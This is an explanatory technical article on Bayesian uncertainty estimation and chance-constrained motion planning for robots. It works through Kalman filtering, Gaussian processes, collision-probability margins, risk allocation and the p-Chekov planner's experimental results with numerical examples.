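# Bayesian methods for safe and interpretable robot motion planning

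## Motion planning, learned policies and Bayesian uncertainty

Motion planning is the problem of finding a sequence of positions or movements, called a motion plan, that takes a robot from its start to its goal without a collision. A warehouse vehicle needs a motion plan to reach a shelf, and a robot arm needs one to lift a cup out of a dishwasher. Both robots act on incomplete knowledge, because sensors are noisy, maps go out of date and people move unpredictably. Bayesian methods express this uncertainty as probabilities and update them when new measurements arrive. These probabilities can help engineers limit the risk that a robot takes, and can help people see why it moves as it does and when they should not rely on it.

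### What a planner computes and what a policy computes

A planner works on a numerical description of the robot, called its configuration. Two coordinates are enough for a small vehicle that can slide in any direction. A vehicle that also turns needs a third number for its heading, and an arm with seven joints needs seven angles. All the robot's configurations together form the configuration space. Obstacles rule out some of them, and the plan must stay within the rest, called the free space. Working out the exact shape of the free space usually takes too much computation, but a program can quickly test a single configuration by calculating where each part of the robot would be and checking for overlap with an obstacle.

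Where speeds matter as well as positions, the description includes both and goes by the name of state. Write xₜ for the state at time step t and uₜ for the control that the robot applies, such as a steering angle. A typical planning problem then reads:

minimise c(x₀, u₀) + c(x₁, u₁) + … + c(xₙ₋₁, uₙ₋₁)

subject to xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ), with every xₜ in the free space, every uₜ within the motor limits, x₀ at the start and xₙ at the goal.

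The function f is a model of how the robot moves. The cost c adds up the quantities the designer wants to reduce, such as travel time, energy use or jerky movement. The constraints are conditions the plan must meet even if doing so raises the cost. *A Unifying Variational Framework for Gaussian Process Motion Planning* lists the demands a planner has to balance: respecting joint and motor limits, moving smoothly and stably, avoiding obstacles and, ideally, allowing for noise and model errors. Bayesian methods address the last of these demands.

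Planners differ mostly in how they search. The simplest lay a grid over the configuration space and look for the best chain of free cells. With 100 cells per coordinate, a vehicle with two coordinates needs 10,000 cells and an arm with seven joints needs 10¹⁴, so grids suit only small problems. Sampling-based planners draw configurations at random, discard those in collision, link neighbours by straight segments and search the network. If a path exists, the probability of missing it falls towards zero with more samples, but these planners can never prove that no path exists. Other planners start from a rough path and bend it step by step until it stops improving.

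All of these let an engineer investigate a decision afterwards. If a vehicle swings left around a pallet, the engineer can delete the pallet from the map, rerun the planner and see whether the swing disappears. The engineer can also compare the cost of the chosen path with that of the rejected path on the right.

A learned policy is a rule, often a trained neural network, that maps what the robot observes to its next action. One common way to obtain it is behaviour cloning, in which the robot imitates recorded demonstrations. *Bayesian Gaussian mixture model for robotic policy imitation* (2019) describes such a policy as p(uₜ | xₜ), the probability of a control command uₜ given the current state xₜ. Another way is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the policy improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward.

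The largest policies of this kind are vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) describes how one of them, SmolVLA, works. The policy receives an image of the workspace, an image from a camera on the robot's wrist, the instruction, and the robot's joint and gripper state. A vision-language network turns these into vectors. A second network, the action expert, starts from random noise and refines it in ten steps into a block of 50 actions with seven numbers each, or 350 numbers in total. The computation contains no explicit list of obstacles, no cost for an alternative movement and no search that rejected it. To find out what the policy would do without an obstacle such as a pallet, someone has to remove it and watch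 another rollout (a run from a starting situation to its end).

Planners, like learned policies, can be unsafe. A planner that treats a faulty estimate as exact will produce a path that is consistent with the estimate but runs into the pallet. Both need a measure of uncertainty. A planner's uncertainty is mainly about where things are and how the robot will move, while a policy's also includes whether its training data cover the current situation.

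In principle, a planner could search over beliefs (probability distributions on the state) instead of states. This problem is a partially observable Markov decision process. Its best solutions include movements that serve only to gain information, such as edging forward to look around a corner. Most robots cannot compute exact solutions, so one program usually estimates the state and its uncertainty, and another uses the result to plan.

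### Bayes' rule and one obstacle

The estimate comes from Bayes' rule. For an unknown quantity x and a measurement z it states:

p(x | z) = p(z | x) p(x) / p(z)

The prior p(x) gives the probability of each possible x before the measurement. The likelihood p(z | x) is the probability of the sensor reading z given x. Multiplying the two and dividing by p(z), so that the total is one, gives the posterior p(x | z). The posterior then becomes the prior for the next measurement.

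Take a vehicle that drives along a lane with an obstacle beside it. According to the vehicle's map, the obstacle's distance from the lane centre has a normal distribution with mean 2.0 m and standard deviation 0.2 m. A range sensor whose errors also have a standard deviation of 0.2 m then reads 2.2 m. Both variances are 0.04 m², so the posterior is proportional to

exp(−(x − 2.0)² / 0.08) × exp(−(2.2 − x)² / 0.08)

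The two squares add up to 2(x − 2.1)² plus a constant, so the product is proportional to exp(−(x − 2.1)² / 0.04). This is again a normal distribution, with mean 2.1 m, variance 0.02 m² and standard deviation 0.141 m.

*An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering* (Pei, Fussell and colleagues, 2017) gives a shorter route to the same numbers. It uses the precision, which is the inverse of the variance. When two estimates are combined, their precisions add, and each estimate gets a weight proportional to its precision. Both precisions are 25, so the sum is 50 and each weight is one half. If the sensor's standard deviation were 0.1 m, the precisions would be 25 and 100. The reading would then get four fifths of the weight, and the posterior would have mean 2.16 m and standard deviation 0.089 m. The less precise estimate still helps, because discarding it would leave a standard deviation of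 0.1 m.

The posterior's standard deviation does not depend on the reading. Had the sensor read 3.0 m, five standard deviations from the prior mean, the posterior mean would be 2.5 m and its standard deviation would still be 0.141 m. A person would suspect a broken sensor or a moved obstacle, but the formula does not account for either possibility.

Pei and colleagues also state two conditions, and both can fail on a real robot. The errors of the two sources must be uncorrelated. If the same sensor produced the map and the new reading, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the true standard deviation of the average is 0.173 m, but the robot calculates 0.141 m and is overconfident. The sources must also be free of systematic error, which repeated measurement does not remove. If the sensor always reads 0.1 m too far, the standard deviation shrinks to 0.04 m after 24 readings, but the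 estimate is still off by almost 0.1 m. Correct algebra therefore does not guarantee calibration, which means that stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies.

### Lack of knowledge and randomness

The obstacle is at a definite distance, but the vehicle has only an estimate of it, which more good readings would make more precise. This uncertainty is epistemic because it comes from a lack of knowledge. The scatter among individual readings is aleatoric. It comes from randomness in the sensor, and taking more readings does not reduce it.

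Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference between these two kinds of uncertainty with a weather forecaster. She can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50 per cent, or she can give 20 per cent as her best estimate while having too little data to be confident in it. The percentage alone does not show how confident she is.

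Keller and colleagues describe a learned policy's epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about which actions the training demonstrations imply in a given situation. Aleatoric uncertainty arises when demonstrators solve the same task in several valid ways, or when the outcome of a contact is partly random. If half the demonstrators passed a pallet on the left and half on the right, a policy trained on their runs will correctly spread its predictions over both directions, and further demonstrations would confirm the split. The situation is more dangerous if no demonstrator ever met a pallet, because the policy may then output one direction with little spread.

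*Bayesian Gaussian mixture model for robotic policy imitation* compares Bayesian and non-Bayesian versions of its model. In the non-Bayesian version, the spread of the predicted commands reflects only the variation among the demonstrations, while the Bayesian version also includes uncertainty where the robot is far from any demonstration.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than their definitions suggest. A coin toss is the standard example of aleatoric uncertainty. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, which would make the uncertainty epistemic. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) concludes that the split depends on the chosen model class for many practical sources of uncertainty, with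 radioactive decay and quantum measurement as exceptions because their randomness is a matter of physical law. In robot motion planning, if a model contains only pedestrians' positions and speeds, whether a pedestrian steps off the kerb is noise. If the model also includes where the person wants to go, part of that noise becomes uncertainty that the robot could reduce by observing the direction of the person's glance.

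A more serious difficulty concerns the usual description of epistemic uncertainty as the reducible part. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, starts from the standard decomposition. Let Y be the outcome to predict, D the data and J a hidden fact about the world. Then, averaged over the possible data,

H(Y | D) = H(Y | J, D) + I(J; Y | D)

where H measures total uncertainty as entropy. The first term on the right is what would remain for someone who knew J, the aleatoric part. The second, the mutual information between J and Y, is the usual measure of the epistemic part.

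Young then constructs a case in which the measure does not match the description. All the training data come from one situation, where outcomes are fair coin flips. In a second situation, absent from the data, a hidden bit determines the outcome. The uncertainty about the second situation is one bit, all of it epistemic according to the formula. It stays at one bit however much data is collected from the first situation, but a single observation from the second removes it.

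A vehicle whose demonstrations all took place on dry floors is in a similar position. Ten thousand more dry runs may teach it nothing about how it brakes on a wet floor. Sampling from conditions that include wet floors helps little if they are very rare. If one run in 10,000 is wet, a set of 1,000 runs has a 90 per cent chance of containing none. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data removes and a part that only data from a different source can remove. In one construction, based on Gaussian processes, more of the same data even increase the epistemic term. This distinction matters for robots because the easiest data to collect are nearly always more of the same.

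Some researchers doubt that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is the right starting point. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues for starting with the decision and the loss a wrong choice would cause. Hüllermeier and Waegeman themselves note that the source of uncertainty may not matter to an agent that has to decide immediately. A vehicle already level with the obstacle needs the total uncertainty about the gap. The distinction is more useful earlier, while the robot can still slow down for another look, call a person or ask for more demonstrations.

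### Estimating where the robot is

For the state of the robot itself, the classic tool is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960. It repeats two steps. In the prediction step the filter moves the old estimate forward with the motion model and enlarges the variance, since every movement adds some error. In the update step it combines the prediction with a new measurement by the same rule as in the obstacle example. With a predicted value x₁ of variance σ₁² and a measurement x₂ of variance σ₂²:

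K = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

new estimate = x₁ + K (x₂ − x₁), new variance = (1 − K) σ₁²

The factor K, called the Kalman gain, is near 0 when the prediction is much more precise than the measurement, and near 1 in the opposite case.

Suppose the vehicle knows its position along the lane with a variance of 0.01 m², a standard deviation of 0.1 m. It drives one metre, and wheel slip adds another 0.01 m², so the predicted variance is 0.02 m². A beacon measurement with an error variance of 0.02 m² then gives a Kalman gain of K = 0.5 and reduces the variance to 0.01 m². With one such measurement per metre, each measurement removes the variance added since the last one. If no measurements arrive for eight metres, the variance rises to 0.09 m² and the standard deviation to 0.3 m. This greater uncertainty is a reason for a planner that takes it into account to keep the vehicle further from the walls.

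Real states have several components, so covariance matrices replace variances. *State Estimation* (2026) writes the update as the same weighted average, in which the inverse matrices add: Σ⁻¹ = Σ₁⁻¹ + Σ₂⁻¹. The matrices also let the filter correct its estimates of quantities that no sensor measures. If the vehicle turns out to be further along than predicted, it has probably been driving faster than assumed, and the covariance between position and speed determines how much the filter adjusts its speed estimate.

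Textbooks often derive the Kalman filter from Bayes' rule with Gaussian noise. Pei and colleagues call it a misconception that the filter works only under that assumption. Finding the best linear combination of estimates requires only their means, variances and covariances. Converting a standard deviation into a probability of collision, however, also requires knowing the shape of the distribution.

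The linear motion model is a tighter restriction, because a turning vehicle already violates it. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues, 2025) reviews the usual methods for handling nonlinear motion. The extended Kalman filter replaces the true model with a linear approximation at the current estimate, which introduces errors. Sigma-point filters pass a few chosen states through the true model, and their accuracy depends on a parameter that sets how far those states lie from the mean. Particle filters represent the belief with many weighted samples. They can handle a belief with two separate peaks, as when a robot cannot tell two identical corridors apart, but greater accuracy requires more computing time.

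### Estimating an unknown function

A Kalman filter needs a model of how the robot moves, but part of that model is sometimes unknown, such as how much the wheels slip at each speed. A Gaussian process (GP) can represent the unknown part. It is a probability distribution over functions that gives each input a predicted value and a variance. As *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018) explains, the user encodes prior knowledge in a mean function and a kernel k(x, x′), which sets the covariance between the function's values at x and x′. The posterior given the data is also a GP.

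Let K be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, k(x) the vector of kernel values between a new input x and the training inputs, y the observed values and λ the variance of the observation noise, also called the ridge. With a prior mean of zero, the predicted value and its variance are:

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

*Posterior Variance Analysis of Gaussian Processes with Application to Average Learning Curves* (2019) uses this form for noisy data, and *Global Optimization of Gaussian Process Acquisition Functions Using a Piecewise-Linear Kernel Approximation* (2024) gives the noise-free case, where λ is zero. The posterior variance is the prior variance minus a term for the information the data provide about the function at x.

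One data point is enough to show the behaviour. With the Gaussian kernel k = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²), where d is the distance between two inputs and the bandwidth ℓ is the distance over which the function stays similar, the prior variance is 1. With λ = 0.01, the matrix inverse becomes division by 1.01, so the variance is 1 − k² / 1.01.

| Distance from the data point | Kernel value k | Predicted value, if the observed value was 1 | Variance |
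|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| half a bandwidth | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| one bandwidth | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| two bandwidths | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| three bandwidths | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9999 |

At the data point, the only remaining variance comes from noise. Three bandwidths away, the prediction is back at the prior mean of zero and the variance is practically what it was before any data. A second data point helps most where both points are near. Midway between two points that each lie one bandwidth away, the variance is 0.36, compared with 0.64 with only one of them.

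This return to high uncertainty far from the data makes GPs attractive for safety, but it depends on the kernel, which is an assumption. Doubling the bandwidth lowers the variance from 0.64 to 0.23 at the same place, without any new measurement. The variance formula also leaves out the observed values y, so for a fixed kernel and ridge, the variance depends on how close the data are and is the same whether they fit the model well or badly. Zhou and colleagues list the choice of kernel among the fundamental limitations of GP-based learning, along with sensitivity to outliers, the Gaussian assumptions, the amount of data needed for high-dimensional problems and the computation needed for large data sets. The standard method factorises a matrix with one row per data point, so computing time grows with the cube of the number of points. Keller and colleagues still find exact computation practical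 for about 10,000 points.

### Approximations for large networks

A policy that works from camera images has far too many inputs for a plain GP on the pixels. A Bayesian neural network instead puts a probability distribution on its weights w. The posterior is p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D), and a prediction averages the network's outputs over all weight settings, each counted by its posterior probability. For all but very small networks, nobody can compute this average exactly, so robots use approximations.

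After ordinary training, the Laplace approximation places a Gaussian distribution around the network's final weights, with a width set by the curvature of the training loss. The approximation describes only the region around one solution. Zhou and colleagues report that it overfits as models become more complex.

Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions and searches it for the member closest to the true posterior. The most common choice, the mean-field family, treats all weights as independent. This discards the strong correlations between them, and Zhou and colleagues list underestimated variance as an unsolved problem of the method. According to Keller and colleagues, the underestimate can occur in the gaps between separate regions of training data. For a robot, those gaps may be situations that fall between two well-practised tasks, and its model could be overconfident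 there.

Monte Carlo dropout requires less computation. During training, dropout switches off a random part of the network at each step so that the network does not depend on any single unit. If dropout is left on after training, running the same input many times gives a spread of outputs, which is used to estimate the posterior's spread. Zhou and colleagues consider the method suitable for large networks and tight time limits, but caution that its uncertainty estimates are not consistent. Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws weight settings from the posterior one after another, gives more reliable approximations but becomes slow with large data sets.

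Many practitioners skip the posterior and train an ensemble of several copies of the network, each with different random starting weights. The copies should agree where the data determine the answer and differ elsewhere, so their disagreement is a sign of epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble requires at least twice the training and twice the computation at run time. Keller and colleagues also cite evidence that the members often converge to similar functions, and that their spread can follow aleatoric noise more closely than the density of the data.

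Young's objection goes further, with proofs for two opposite training regimes. In the first, training on a whole population of tasks drives every ensemble member towards the same best predictor, so their disagreement falls to zero even when the true epistemic uncertainty stays positive. In the second, the members fit one fixed data set perfectly, and their disagreement is leftover randomness from the starting weights, scaled by a training setting. Changing that setting changes the reported uncertainty without adding any information about the world. In Young's experiments, the disagreement fell by three orders of magnitude while the true uncertainty stayed the same, and the formula for the perfect-fit regime matched the measurements with a median error of 1.9 per cent. Real ensembles fall somewhere between these two idealised regimes. An ensemble score on the wrong scale may still rank situations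 correctly, but that ranking needs to be tested on the robot in question, and the score should not be used as a posterior variance in a safety calculation.

Keller and colleagues instead leave the policy as it is and compute a GP variance on its internal vectors, which needs only one trained network. The method works only if the network maps unfamiliar inputs to vectors that lie apart from those of familiar inputs, and ordinary training does not enforce this.

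### What interpretability means here

Writers on robots use the word interpretability for at least three things, and Bayesian methods do not supply all of them equally.

A model can be interpretable in the sense that a person can read it. The Kalman filter is readable, at least for small problems, because the gain shows how much weight the measurement received and anyone can check the arithmetic by hand. A GP with a single bandwidth is nearly as readable, because the bandwidth sets how far away a past observation can be and still affect a prediction. Adding a variance to each of a network's millions of weights does not make the network readable, and if anything makes it harder to read, because it doubles the number of parameters.

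Another kind of interpretability is an explanation that a person or program gives after a particular movement, for example that the vehicle went left because the gap on the right was narrower than its margin. The system itself does not have to be readable. Such an explanation can sound right and still misdescribe the computation that produced the movement.

The remaining meaning of interpretability is a signal of when not to trust the output. A high variance indicates that the policy is acting far from its training data. The signal may also be more detailed. Keller and colleagues score each input separately, so an operator can learn whether the camera image or the written instruction is unfamiliar. Neither the variance nor the scores explain why the policy chose its action, and Keller and colleagues' results also led them to discuss why an unfamiliar situation need not end in failure. Conversely,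 a small decision tree is perfectly readable but gives no warning in situations its author never considered.

Two reviews by Chengmin Zhou and co-authors claim that Bayesian uncertainty supports both safety and interpretability. *Bayesian inference for data-efficient, explainable, and safe robotic motion planning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) credits Bayesian inference with quantifying a policy's uncertainty, providing guarantees on the safety and quality of a robot's motions, using training data more efficiently, and narrowing the gap between simulation and reality. It treats interpretable and safe planning as a joint benefit. The 2025 review lists data efficiency, generalisation, interpretability and safety as advantages over an ordinary black-box network, and attributes all four, directly or indirectly, to uncertainty quantification.

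The later review also rates families of methods from poor to excellent. It rates the benchmark, model-free RL without Bayesian additions, "poor" for both interpretability and safety. It rates most Bayesian methods "good" for interpretability and "acceptable" for safety. These ratings are the reviewers' judgement from the literature and do not come from a common experiment, and the interpretability ratings are not based on tests with human readers.

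Zhou and colleagues define interpretability as a clear mechanism and results that people can understand, which covers both readable models and later explanations. However, they justify most of their "good" interpretability ratings by saying that the methods quantify the uncertainty of a policy or some of its parts. An uncertainty estimate is a warning signal and does not by itself make a mechanism clear. They give the only "excellent" rating to generative models, because the decoder or denoising network lets people see a picture of the planned motion.

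The 2025 review is more careful about safety than its summary is. It says that uncertainty quantification shows how uncertain a policy is, but "safety of policy is still unknown". Bayesian optimisation, which uses a GP to choose the next setting to try, gets the top rating because of an added rule that keeps the search within settings the model currently classes as safe and cautiously enlarges that set as results come in. In the other cases described, something also has to act on the variance, either a penalty on risky outcomes or a separate controller that keeps the robot within a stable region. Knowing an obstacle's distance to within 0.141 m does not make a vehicle safer unless that figure changes how it drives.

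## Limiting the probability of collision

The vehicle in the last section estimates that the obstacle beside its lane is 2.1 m from the lane centre, with a standard deviation of 0.141 m. No margin makes a collision impossible under this estimate, because a normal distribution gives some probability to every distance. An engineer can instead require the probability of a collision to stay at or below a chosen limit δ, which is called a chance constraint. If the obstacle's surface is flat and the errors are normally distributed, this constraint becomes an ordinary minimum distance, which almost any planner can handle.

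### The margin for one flat surface

Let g be the gap between the side of the vehicle and the surface, so that a collision means g < 0. If the estimate of g has mean m and standard deviation s, then

P(g < 0) = Φ(−m / s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Setting this to at most δ and solving for m gives

m ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) × s

The factor Φ⁻¹(1 − δ), the normal quantile, is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability δ. For δ = 1 per cent it is 2.33, so the margin is 2.33 × 0.141 = 0.33 m, and the side of the vehicle must stay within 1.77 m of the lane centre.

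| Permitted probability δ | Normal quantile | Margin in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.18 m |
| 5% | 1.64 | 0.23 m |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.33 m |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.44 m |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 0.53 m |

If the errors are normally distributed, each tenfold cut in risk below 1 per cent requires only about 10 cm more clearance. But such small probabilities depend on the far tail of the distribution, where a wrong noise model distorts the estimate most. The constraint also treats a light scrape and a full-speed crash as the same event. Measures such as conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst outcomes, address this by taking severity into account.

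In two or three dimensions, the uncertainty in position has a covariance matrix Σ, and only the variance perpendicular to the surface matters. This is s² = nᵀΣn, where n is the unit normal to the surface. If the vehicle's position has a standard deviation of 0.3 m along the lane and 0.1 m across it, then at δ = 1 per cent the vehicle needs a margin of 0.23 m from a wall beside the lane and 0.70 m from a wall across the end of it. If the obstacle's position is also uncertain, and the two errors are independent, their variances add. For example, adding an obstacle variance of 0.02 m² to the vehicle's sideways variance of 0.01 m² gives a standard deviation of 0.173 m and a margin of 0.40 m.

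Obstacles with corners need one more step. *Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles by Quantifying Uncertainties of Deep Learning-enabled Environment Perception* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) draws a four-edged polygon around the autonomous vehicle. Another car's centre lies inside the polygon only if it lies on the inner side of all four edges, so the probability of a collision cannot exceed the smallest of the four separate probabilities. Each of these comes from solving the margin formula for the probability. The bound errs on the safe side, sometimes by a lot. If a car sits off one corner and has an independent 10 per cent chance of being inside each of the two nearest edges, the true probability is about 1 per cent, while the bound is 10 per cent.

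### From one moment to a whole trajectory

A planner usually checks for collisions at a series of points along the path, called waypoints. Let pᵢ be the collision probability at waypoint i. The probability P of a collision at one or more waypoints then satisfies

largest pᵢ ≤ P ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The right-hand side is the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality. Twenty checks at 1 per cent each therefore allow a total of up to 20 per cent. To keep the total within 1 per cent, the planner can split it evenly and permit 0.05 per cent at each waypoint. The quantile then rises to 3.29 and the margin to 0.47 m. This cancels the benefit of the range reading, since without it the standard deviation would be 0.2 m and a single check at 1 per cent would need the same margin.

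The extra caution is unnecessary in this example. The obstacle does not move, so if the vehicle's position is known exactly, the only unknown is the obstacle's distance from the path. On a straight path beside a flat surface, that distance is the same at all twenty checks, so they either all pass or all fail. The total probability of collision is therefore 1 per cent, and 0.33 m is enough.

In the opposite case, an independent gust pushes a vehicle sideways at each of 20 waypoints, with a 1 per cent chance of collision each time. The total risk is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent, which is close to the union bound of 20 per cent. Most real robots face both map errors that last for the whole run and disturbances that change from moment to moment.

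Dai, Hofmann and Williams (2019), in *Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots*, use the union bound and leave the correlation between waypoints to future research. They also point out that checking only the waypoints misses collisions between them. Adding waypoints shortens the unchecked gaps, but if the allowed collision probability is split evenly, it also reduces each waypoint's share. Increasing the number of waypoints from 20 to 200 raises the margin in the example from 0.47 m to 0.55 m, even though the obstacle and sensor are the same.

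### Dividing the permitted risk unevenly

An even split also wastes allowance on waypoints where the risk is low. In 2008 Ono and Williams proposed risk allocation, which lets the planner give more of the total to waypoints where risk is hard to avoid. The union bound still holds as long as the allowances add up to no more than the total.

Suppose eighteen of the twenty waypoints lie in open space, where the risk of collision is practically zero. The other two are 0.39 m from the obstacle, where the risk is 0.3 per cent each. The union bound gives a total of 0.6 per cent, which is within the limit of 1 per cent. The even split still rejects the path, because it allows each waypoint only 0.05 per cent.

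*Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (Dai, Schaffert and colleagues, 2018) introduced p-Chekov, a planner for robot arms that has a rule for this situation. If a waypoint's risk r is well below its allowance δ, the planner reduces the allowance to αδ + (1 − α)r, with α between 0 and 1. It then divides the released amount among the waypoints that exceed their allowances, in proportion to their excess. With α = 0.5, the allowances of the eighteen open waypoints drop to 0.025 per cent each, which releases 0.45 per cent in total. The allowances of the two tight waypoints rise to 0.275 per cent each, which is still too little. Another round releases 0.225 per cent more and raises them to 0.39 per cent each, and the path passes.

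Ono and Williams's own algorithm, iterative risk allocation, instead starts with a path that already meets the even split and shortens it. It takes unused allowance from the safe waypoints and gives it to those where the limit prevents a shorter path. It then plans again with the new allowances, and repeats the process until the path hardly gets shorter. Neither rule removes the caution that comes from treating one lasting error as twenty separate ones.

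### Checking risk while a tree grows

The margin determines which positions are acceptable, but the planner still has to find a path through them. Chance-constrained RRT (CC-RRT), which Luders, Kothari and How presented in 2010, does this with a rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT). The tree begins as a single node, the robot's current state. In each round the program draws a random point, picks a node near it and simulates the robot's motion from that node towards the point. At every step of the simulation, it predicts the mean and covariance of the robot's position and calculates the collision probability for each obstacle. If these probabilities add up to less than the limit, the step becomes a new node; otherwise the branch ends there. Once a branch reaches the goal, the program has a path, and it keeps growing the tree to look for a better one until time runs out.

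For a linear motion model, the covariance follows Σₜ₊₁ = AΣₜAᵀ + Q, where A describes how the state changes in one step and Q is the noise added by the motion. Uncertainty therefore grows along a branch unless the program also predicts measurements. Suppose the vehicle's sideways variance starts at 0.01 m² and grows by 0.01 m² per metre, and the path leads through a doorway with 0.6 m to spare on each side. The risk of hitting the frame is 0.27 per cent if the doorway is three metres along the path and 4.6 per cent if it is eight metres along. With a limit of 1 per cent, the tree can grow through the doorway at three metres but not at eight.

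Checking each node separately limits the risk of collision at each moment, but not over the whole path. To limit the total risk, the program also has to add up the risk along each branch. This sum is a union bound, so it again makes the plan overly cautious.

### Counting collisions in simulated runs

Monte Carlo simulation can estimate the probability of collision without the union bound. The program simulates the whole path many times with random errors and counts the runs that contain a collision. It draws a lasting error, such as the error in the obstacle's estimated distance, once per run, and draws a new value for a temporary disturbance at every step. In the obstacle example, the share of runs with a collision would tend towards 1 per cent for a margin of 0.33 m, however many waypoints the path has. The obstacles can have any shape that the collision checker can handle.

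The drawback is that the estimate needs many simulated runs. With N runs and a true collision probability p, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N). At p = 1 per cent, this is about one percentage point for 100 runs and a tenth of a point for 10,000. A hundred runs without a collision are weak evidence that the risk is below 1 per cent, because a path with a 1 per cent risk produces that result 37 per cent of the time. An engineer needs 299 runs, all without a collision, to be 95 per cent confident that the risk is below 1 per cent. The estimate can also be only as good as the noise model used to simulate the errors.

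Janson and colleagues (2018) used such estimates in a planner called Monte Carlo Motion Planning. As Dai and colleagues describe it, the planner enlarges all obstacles by the same amount and plans a path as if there were no uncertainty. It then adjusts the enlargement until the path is exactly as safe as the user asked. Dai and colleagues object that using one enlargement for the whole scene ignores differences in risk along the path, and that the method needs obstacles with simple shapes.

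### Robot arms with seven joints

For an arm, the margin formula itself is hard to apply. The obstacles are shapes in ordinary space, whereas the planner works with seven joint angles, and no simple formula describes a table or a pole in those seven dimensions. p-Chekov gets round this by testing individual arm positions, in the following cycle:

1. A roadmap computed in advance supplies a rough path, and an optimiser called TrajOpt smooths and shortens it as if there were no noise.
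2. The program predicts the distribution of the joint angles at each waypoint. It assumes that the robot will use a Kalman filter to estimate its state and a feedback controller to correct deviations.
3. It estimates the collision probability at each waypoint and compares it with the waypoint's allowance.
4. If every waypoint passes, the arm can start to move. If some fail, TrajOpt has to keep a greater distance from obstacles there, the program reallocates the permitted risk, and the cycle starts again from the improved path.

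Estimating the probabilities is the slow part. In a kitchen scene with 55 obstacles, Dai and colleagues measured about 0.2 seconds for 100 collision checks. At that speed, 10,000 random samples would take 20 seconds per waypoint. p-Chekov instead uses quadrature, which replaces random samples with a few fixed ones. Each of the seven joints takes two values, one standard deviation above and one below the planned angle. Checking the resulting 2⁷ = 128 combinations takes about a quarter of a second per waypoint.

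The estimate is very coarse. All 128 combinations carry equal weight, so the result can only be a multiple of 1/128, or 0.78 per cent. If a 10 per cent limit on the total collision probability is split evenly over twenty waypoints, each is allowed 0.5 per cent, so a waypoint passes only if all 128 tested positions are clear. The test can therefore reject a path with a tiny risk, and it can miss a thin obstacle that lies between the tested positions.

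Dai and colleagues tested the 2018 version on a simulated Baxter, a robot with seven-joint arms, with a 10 per cent limit on the probability of collision. They used 500 pairs of start and goal positions in each of two tabletop scenes and executed every plan 100 times with noise. For comparison, they ran the same planner without its risk checks.

| | Pole scene, no risk checks | Pole scene, p-Chekov | Container scene, no risk checks | Container scene, p-Chekov |
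|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average planning time | 1.1 s | 19.3 s | 1.3 s | 31.2 s |
| Runs with a collision | 27.5% | 11.4% | 41.0% | 16.5% |
| Average path length | 0.51 rad | 0.68 rad | 0.60 rad | 0.84 rad |
| Plans that met the limit | not reported | 87.6% | not reported | 82.2% |

A plan "met the limit" if it collided in no more than 15 of its 100 runs. This is lenient, since a plan with a true risk of 15 per cent would pass more than half the time, but it matters little because hardly any plans were near the limit. Those that met it collided in about 0.1 per cent of runs, a hundredth of what the user had allowed, and those that missed it collided in 88 per cent. The overall collision rate of 11.4 per cent in the pole scene, though close to the target of 10 per cent, is therefore an average of very safe plans and plans that usually collided.

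The user therefore has little control over the actual risk. In the 2019 experiments, where the arm measured its own joint angles, Dai and colleagues tightened the limit from 10 to 5 per cent. The collision rate barely changed, going from 7.7 to 7.6 per cent in the pole scene and from 36.3 to 36.8 per cent in the container scene. They suggest that the tighter limit made more of the tasks impossible, and that the planner's attempts at those tasks tended to collide.

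The results in the table exclude tasks whose start or goal position alone had an estimated risk above 15 per cent. Without this filter, and with the same camera-style measurement of the hand's position, the share of plans that met the limit fell to 77.5 per cent in the pole scene and 44.2 per cent in the container scene. None of the unfiltered runs in the pole scene reached the maximum number of planning cycles, which suggests that p-Chekov's risk test had passed the plans that went on to collide. The failures therefore seem to result from errors in the risk estimate as well as the difficulty of the tasks. About a tenth of the plans in that scene missed the limit only because of collisions between waypoints.

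Better sensing helped more than a tighter limit. With joint measurements, a 5 per cent limit and the filter, 98.4 per cent of plans met the limit in the pole scene and 93.8 per cent in the container scene. Planning took 5.4 and 10.4 seconds respectively. Iterative risk allocation, which the 2019 version runs while the arm is moving, mainly shortened the paths. In the filtered pole tasks with hand-position measurements where it had room to improve the plan, it cut the average path length from 0.81 to 0.77 radians and raised the share of plans that met the limit from 82.2 to 84.2 per cent.

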